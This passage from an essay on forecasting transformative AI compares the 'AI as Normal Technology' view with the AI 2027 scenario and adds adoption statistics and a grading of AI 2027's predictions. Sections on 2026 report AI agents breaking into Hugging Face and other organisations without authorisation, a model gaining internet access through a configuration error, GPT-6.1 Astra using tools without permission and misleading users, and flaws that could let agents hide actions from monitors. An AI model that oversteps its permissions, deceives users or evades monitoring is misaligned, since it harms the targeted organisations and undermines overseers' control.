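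Such alternatives can greatly improve the odds. If a technology needs five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, all five succeed only 0.5⁵, or 3%, of the time. Now suppose each step has three independent routes, each with a 50% chance of working, and any one of them is enough. A step fails only if all three routes fail, which happens 12.5% of the time, so it succeeds 87.5% of the time. The chance of completing all five steps is then 0.875⁵, or 51%.

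But routes are rarely independent. Oak Ridge's three kinds of uranium enrichment plant were different machines, yet all of them needed uranium ore and a great deal of electricity, and none would have helped if a chain reaction had turned out to be impossible. Waymo, Cruise and their rivals looked like several attempts at a driverless car, but all of them had to deal with the same rare events. A simple way to include this is to suppose that on some steps the three routes share a single fate, so that all succeed or all fail:

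| Chance that the routes share one fate | Success on one step | Success on all five |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 87.5% | 51% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 69% | 15% |
| 100% | 50% | 3% |

Even modest correlation between routes removes much of the benefit of having several. If the routes always succeed or fail together, three are no better than one. Correlation between steps, however, raises the chance that all of them succeed. If one factor, such as a generous budget, determines whether every step succeeds, all five succeed half the time even with one route each.

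Gwern recognises that some technologies have a step with no real alternatives. He compares two ways of producing a human genome to order. One is to breed and select embryos over many generations in the laboratory, which requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again. He thinks there is probably only one effective procedure for that step. The other is to build the genome chemically, which several competing methods could do. Although embryo selection had a considerable head start, he expected synthesis to win because researchers could switch to another method if one stalled.

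The same reasoning gives a rough idea of dates. Suppose each attempt takes three years and has a 50% chance of success, and engineers always have another route to try. They need two attempts per step on average, so five steps take an average of 30 years. Someone who expected each step to work the first time would have predicted 15, so a project with enough routes can be almost certain to succeed and still take twice as long as planned. If the engineers try three routes at once, the average drops to about 17 years, at three times the cost per year. The Manhattan Project made roughly this trade-off with uranium.

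### Famous cases, chosen measures and chosen dates

The cases are a biased sample. People remember the Wrights because aeroplanes became important. Technologies that stayed stuck are seldom cited, so a collection of famous cases exaggerates how reliably obstacles are overcome. It also leaves out dull successes that arrived on time, which makes progress look messier than it is. We can't tell from the cases alone which error is larger.

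Larger datasets have similar problems. Korzekwa and his colleagues started mostly from suspected jumps and strongly favoured advances with a clear measure. Fink and colleagues mostly use major technologies that spread widely in both rich and poor countries. Their average lag of 41 years is therefore an average for successes, since a technology that never arrived would have no lag to include.

The choice of measure can make the same event look gradual or sudden, as it did for aircraft, and the choice of starting date can matter just as much. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype and get an average adoption lag of 37 years. But companies were already selling electric cars in the 1890s, and counting from then would make the lag more than a century. AI's starting date is even more flexible. Its deployment lag is about 70 years so far if AI began with the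 1956 workshop that gave the field its name, and almost nothing if it began with ChatGPT. Someone who already believes that AI will spread slowly or quickly can find a defensible starting date to support that belief.

The eight cases are also not independent of each other. Four are about AI, and all four depend on computer chips. The AI cases are also unfinished, so they can show that a deployment lag was short, but not how long an ongoing one will last. A fairer test would list every technology that engineers called promising in, say, 1960, choose the measures in advance, and follow every technology on the list, including those now forgotten.

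## What the pattern implies for forecasts of transformative AI

Past technologies spread at such different speeds that forecasters cannot date transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did, from history alone. They still draw on history, but they take opposite lessons from it. In April 2025, two groups published influential accounts of AI's future. One expected the largest effects to take decades, while the other described a scenario in which they arrived by 2030.

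### Decades, or a few years

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI to electricity. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a more capable model affects society only through a long chain of steps. Developers have to build products around the model, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step can only happen so fast, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. They think this would still be true if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because most of the limits lie outside the systems. In a talk for the World Bank, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan said the transformative effects would unfold over decades.

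Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who view AI as a "normal technology", do not expect capabilities to stall. Interest in their view surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and the model disappointed many people. They found the surge strange, because their argument doesn't depend on how good the next model is. By the same reasoning, they say, a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their argument.

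The other account, *AI 2027*, is a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. One of its authors explains the plot in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview:

| Date in the scenario | Milestone |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI makes software progress in AI 1.5 times as fast as people alone would |
| Early 2027 | AI comes close to doing all the coding at the leading company |
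| Around the end of 2027 | AI is much better than the best people at every cognitive task |
| 2028 | Robots build more robots, and industry grows explosively |
| 2030 | In one of the two endings, AI systems with their own goals kill almost everyone |

This is a milestone narrative, but it gives a reason why adoption need not be as slow as it was in the past. In it, the first important user is the company that builds the AI, so early use doesn't depend on persuading a hospital or rebuilding a mill. By the time adoption in the wider economy matters, the AI can remove many of the obstacles that would delay a weaker system.

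Fisher and Severini doubt that technical facts can settle a dispute like this. They divide the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and argue that everyone has to answer three questions that are not open to scientific proof. Is intelligence possible without biology, and could people recognise it? How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict? Will innovations multiply faster than bottlenecks? If bottlenecks multiply faster, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady, and if innovations multiply faster, it becomes self-reinforcing. They add that believing general AI is inevitable can help bring it about, because people who believe this will race to build it first.

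There is some truth to this. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the two camps disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now, and that each side grows more certain as new data come in. But beliefs about history sometimes lead to predictions that fail. The forecaster Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil's accelerating curves, fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72%, though he called the forecast notional. About 92% of Americans now use the internet. Nobody can count all the world's bottlenecks and innovations, but researchers can check whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies and whether it can have large effects before it spreads.

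### Fast access and slower use

Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that putting a capability into a product people can reach is only the beginning of putting it to work. The usual evidence for fast adoption is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but AI as Normal Technology points out that the next 100 million took about a year. The social network Threads grew at least as fast at first and then proved somewhat disappointing. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

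Adoption of generative AI looks much lower when measured by hours of use than by number of users. According to figures Narayanan cited, 40% of American adults used it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The corresponding estimate of the rise in labour productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that workers produced about a quarter more in an hour with AI than in an hour without it. These figures are old for this field, and use has grown since.

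Newer figures show steady growth in AI use among American firms. The share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, or about six percentage points a year, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Electric motors' share of all the power used in American factories rose by less than three points a year between 1909 and 1919. But this comparison overstates how much faster AI is spreading, because the Census figure counts a firm that drafts its emails with AI the same as one that has reorganised around it.

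AI use has spread faster than its reported effect on profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than any of this. Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion in the spring of 2026. The figure for those two companies plus xAI was $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, so the total had doubled in less than half a year. One of the *AI 2027* authors told Newman that stories about firms struggling to fit AI into their work should count for little against this trend. Newman replied that the revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology but extraordinarily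 low for systems as capable as the benchmark scores implied. They can both be right, since $60 billion is only about 0.05% of the world's annual output, but three more years of tripling would bring it above 1%.

Several explanations could account for AI companies' revenue doubling while the share of companies reporting a gain in profit stayed at 37%. Existing customers, such as software firms, may be spending far more. This spending is a cost to customers, who may be paying for a reorganisation that has yet to produce anything, as in the J-curve. Competition could also keep profits flat. Narayanan and Kapoor think this happens in legal services, where AI helps both sides of a dispute do more work and neither gains. The 37% figure fits all of these explanations, but they have very different implications for the next ten years.

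AI has spread much faster than earlier technologies when measured by access, and probably also when measured by spending. But nobody has yet shown that firms are reorganising their work around it any faster than factories reorganised around electric motors. When people disagree about whether AI's adoption is unprecedented, those who say it is are usually talking about access and the others about reorganisation.

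### Effects that come before wide adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Events in 2026 count against their claim about risks. In July, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer was using those agents. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

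They could reply that the agents did harm only because OpenAI ran them on computers with a path to the internet, and that the remedy also lay outside the model. OpenAI later cut off internet access when training its most advanced models. That is a fair defence of their view that people can control AI without first making its goals perfectly safe. But the incident still means that forecasters can't infer from slow adoption that risks will emerge slowly. Deliberate misuse doesn't need wide adoption either, since one capable attacker may be enough.

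Benefits inside an AI laboratory are harder to judge. An AI company can adopt its own agents more easily than almost any other organisation, because it understands the tools, employs programmers and needs no licence, but people disagree about what would follow. In the discussion at Second Thoughts, an *AI 2027* author accepted that fully automated research needs more than coding. He said some people expect automated coding to be enough to develop the other skills, while others expect AI's coding ability to carry over to those skills fairly well. The evidence so far is mixed, since agents have done all the engineering for some research projects without making much progress on the research questions.

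If the laboratories succeed anyway, a much better AI could probably supply some of the complements that other industries lack. For example, OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them build AI into their work. An agent that could do those engineers' jobs would remove a cause of delay, and its success would be good evidence for the AI Futures Project's view.

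Other delays come from needing people's consent or waiting for results. The Swedish breast-screening researchers had to wait two years to see which women developed cancer, however good the software was. American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, and AI as Normal Technology uses it as an example of how hard institutions are to reform even when everyone can see the harm in leaving them alone. A brilliant AI could design a replacement, but a lack of designs was probably never the main problem. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation keeps the slow parts from changing.

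Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis may be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also warn that combining their account with *AI 2027* risks contradiction, and that if their account is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. But at least one combination seems consistent. AI could automate most research at a few companies by the early 2030s and still take until the 2040s to change how hospitals are run. *AI 2027* would then be right about research, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about hospitals, and governments would need to have prepared for both.

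### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* includes many numbers so that people can check it, but its title doesn't make clear how literally the team meant the scenario. In an interview with AXRP, Lifland says they tried to describe what they thought most likely on the main points, such as dates and the government's role, and then had to invent details that were individually improbable. When they began writing, 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of the AI it describes, but his median had moved later by the time they published. They made few changes because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting. For the team as a whole, 2027 was close to the most likely year, which can come well before the median because the AI could arrive decades later than that year but only slightly earlier.

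Lifland also describes a problem that affects any scenario. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month. A writer who chose the most likely outcome for every month would therefore leave it out, even though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. A plausible scenario has to include some events that are individually unlikely, and critics can then object to each one.

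AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with the first year's results. It expressed each result as a pace, so that 100% means events moved as fast as predicted and 50% means half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%. In August 2026 the authors put it at about 75%, with revenue ahead of the scenario and the speed-up of research behind. The first grading, with two figures that came out in the discussion at Second Thoughts, shows how much the parts differed:

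| Measure | Prediction | Result | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Well behind |
| OpenAI's annual revenue rate, late 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn | Slightly ahead |
| Date of a $500bn valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 | 44% |
| Coding time horizon at 80% success | Two versions | One result | 66% or 104% |
| Growth in computing power | Several figures | Uncertain | Mostly on pace |
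| Speed-up of AI research | 1.5 times in early 2026 | An informed guess, well below this | 17% |

The time horizon forecast has two grades because the published graph contained an error. Progress was slower than the graph showed but slightly faster than in a central run of the model behind it. The SWE-bench result may look worse than it should because many of the benchmark's harder problems had faulty tests.

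The 65% average comes from averaging the results within each category and then across the categories. Counting every prediction equally gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, mainly because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power. The authors prefer the lower figure because they are more interested in what AI can do with chips than in how many chips companies have.

The choice matters when converting a pace into a date. At a pace of *r*, an event that the scenario placed *m* months after April 2025 arrives *m*/*r* months after April 2025. For example, at a pace of 0.65, an event placed in January 2027, 21 months after April 2025, arrives after about 32 months, in December 2027. The table applies this calculation to the scenario's central year, which runs from full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

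| Pace | Source of the pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 104% | Time horizon, against the authors' model | Late 2026 | Late 2027 |
| 84% | Median of all 15 predictions | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 75% | Overall figure for August 2026 | August 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 65% | Overall figure in the first grading | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 44% | Valuation | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |
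| 17% | Speed-up of research | 2035 | 2041 |

The AI Futures Project did this calculation only for 65%, then moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expects companies to add computing power and staff more slowly in future. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's personal median forecast for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

The last row of the table is the most troubling for the scenario, because research speed-up drives everything that happens in it after 2026. But the authors argue, with good reason, that the 17% figure is misleading. Suppose forecasters think AI makes research 1.3 times as fast and expect 1.5 times a year later. They then discover that the true figure was 1.1 at the start and is 1.3 now. It rose by the 0.2 they predicted, but its measured pace is zero because it has only reached their original starting estimate. Similarly,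 the authors lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their new figure for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the scenario's opening.

If the scenario was wrong about the starting level but right about the growth, the sensible correction is to delay it by about eight months, which would put automated coding in September 2027. If it was also wrong about the growth, 2035 is a better estimate. The data don't yet show which is the case, because nobody can observe the speed-up directly and developers' own estimates of it have been unreliable.

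An average also treats the parts as if fast progress on one could make up for slow progress on another. Revenue above the forecast can pay for more chips, but it can't replace a feedback loop that hasn't started. The slowest necessary milestone determines when the central event happens, so the overall pace could rise from 65% to 75% without bringing that event any closer.

Another objection, from a reader of Second Thoughts, was that *AI 2027* is really two stories, one in which AI improves quickly until early 2027 and a second in which it suddenly takes over most office work. The reader argued that the first coming true would be little evidence for the second. Newman had similarly written that the two camps' predictions do not differ much until AI is very capable. One of the scenario's authors disagreed, and expects that anyone who looks carefully will see plenty of evidence before AI reaches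 that point.

The evidence needed to test forecasts of transformative AI may be hard to collect. The AI Futures Project listed the values it would look for at the end of 2026, including a research speed-up of 1.9 times, a leading company with revenue of $55 billion a year, and a coding time horizon of about three working weeks at 80% success. Three working weeks is 120 hours, but METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Revenue is the easiest of the three to check, but it is the weakest evidence of whether AI is improving itself.

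### The pauses of 2026

Extrapolating a trend in capability also ignores developers' decisions to pause work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models.

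That pause was short. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had ended the pause on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* (2026) reports that the company resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of the models.

OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) explains that this improvement contributed to the problem. OpenAI had designed the model not to give up easily when it met an obstacle, and in tests it sometimes tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. It was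 also more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model did not meet the required standard for staying within its authorised limits.

In Hughes's terms, control had become the reverse salient. GPT-6 Astra had stayed within more of its limits than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's next attempt to make it more persistent undid some of that progress. Persistence also helps a model finish long tasks, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have looked like a success on a graph of time horizons even though customers couldn't use it.

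The delay to products seems to have been brief. OpenAI said it could train further models from the same base, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a one-month delay makes it 16% shorter on a given date than it would have been, a difference that is hard to see on a graph. A forecaster who ignored the pauses would have lost little accuracy in 2026.

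AI also helped to end one of them. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web relies on. This is a small example of AI supplying its own complement, but it wasn't enough by itself. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, had found several more weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

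Three or four short pauses are no basis for predicting the next one. A company can fix a misconfigured network in days, but nobody knows how long it would take to fix a model that deceives its users in ways that testers can't reliably detect. Governments could also impose a pause that a company couldn't end. Kokotajlo and his colleagues foresaw this kind of obstacle. The outcome of their scenario depends on a committee that sees warning signs and votes on whether to slow down, but they set the vote in 2027, after AI had automated most research. Real companies paused earlier, in response to less serious problems, and soon resumed work.

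### Forecasting in stages

Forecasters of AI's effects can avoid several of these problems by predicting a separate date for each stage. Narayanan suggests measuring capabilities with benchmarks, products with studies of how much they help their users, early adoption with surveys, and the changes that follow with economic statistics. The projections below extend three published series from their latest values.

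| Stage | Latest figure | Extrapolation | Likely constraint | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | OpenAI's agents finish 35% of four- to eight-hour research tasks without help (October 2026) | 80% between September and December 2027 | Reliability, and staying within permissions | A persistent model that also passes tests of control |
| Adoption | 22% of American firms use AI (mid-2026) | 50% between late 2029 and early 2031 | Connecting AI to each firm's systems and training staff | Agents that can do most of the installation |
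| Effect | 37% of companies report some effect on profit (2026) | None, since the figure is flat | Reorganising work, checking results | Firms that cut human review without more failures |

In the first two rows, the earlier date assumes an S-curve and the later date assumes a straight line. These ranges are too narrow because each is based on only two readings. An error of one percentage point in the adoption figures would move the date by a year or more, and OpenAI has warned that its researchers may be giving agents different tasks than before. Even so, a single date for "AI does office work" would be meaningless, because the first two stages are two to four years apart and the third has no date.

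Kokotajlo's own record is a warning against assuming that profits must follow once agents can do a day's work. AI as Normal Technology describes the technical predictions in his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as eerily accurate. He has acknowledged that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and has said that AI propaganda proved less effective than he feared. The surveys of forecasters show a similar difference between predictions of next year's scores and predictions of their consequences. A measured trend is good evidence for its own next value, but predicting a consequence that nobody has begun to measure requires a separate argument and usually a much wider range.

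Naming the constraint makes a forecast useful even when the date is wrong. Someone who predicted in 1900 that factories would electrify by 1910, and named old buildings and the price of power as the obstacles, could have watched electricity prices and corrected the date within a few years. Naming the constraint also makes it easier to notice when engineers have found a way around it instead of removing it. For example, an AI model that needed half as many experiments for the same progress would weaken the case that a chip shortage will hold back research.

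The last step is to write down in advance what would change the forecast. Based on the figures in the table, OpenAI's agents should be finishing 60% to 70% of those tasks by June 2027. If they are still below 50%, the trend has broken and the capability date should be later. If the share of companies reporting an effect on profit rises by several points in each of the next two surveys, forecasters will have a trend to extend, and the case for expecting a wait of decades will be weaker.

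Sarma and colleagues propose two such triggers for governments to reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress: AI completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first is clear enough to check, but the second needs a definition before anyone relies on it. OpenAI's agents were already doing about three-quarters of the company's research work in August 2026 if measured by running time, but nowhere near half if measured by central ideas, which OpenAI's researchers still credited almost entirely to people.

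Sarma and colleagues also recommend asking conditional questions. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows very little about whether a particular policy would make it more or less likely. Officials would learn more by asking how the date would change if chip supplies stopped growing, if a serious incident closed the leading laboratories for six months, or if regulators accepted automated diagnosis. Each of these would change a different row of the table. A six-month closure would delay the first row by about six months and might hardly affect the third, since many firms have yet to reorganise around the AI they can already buy.
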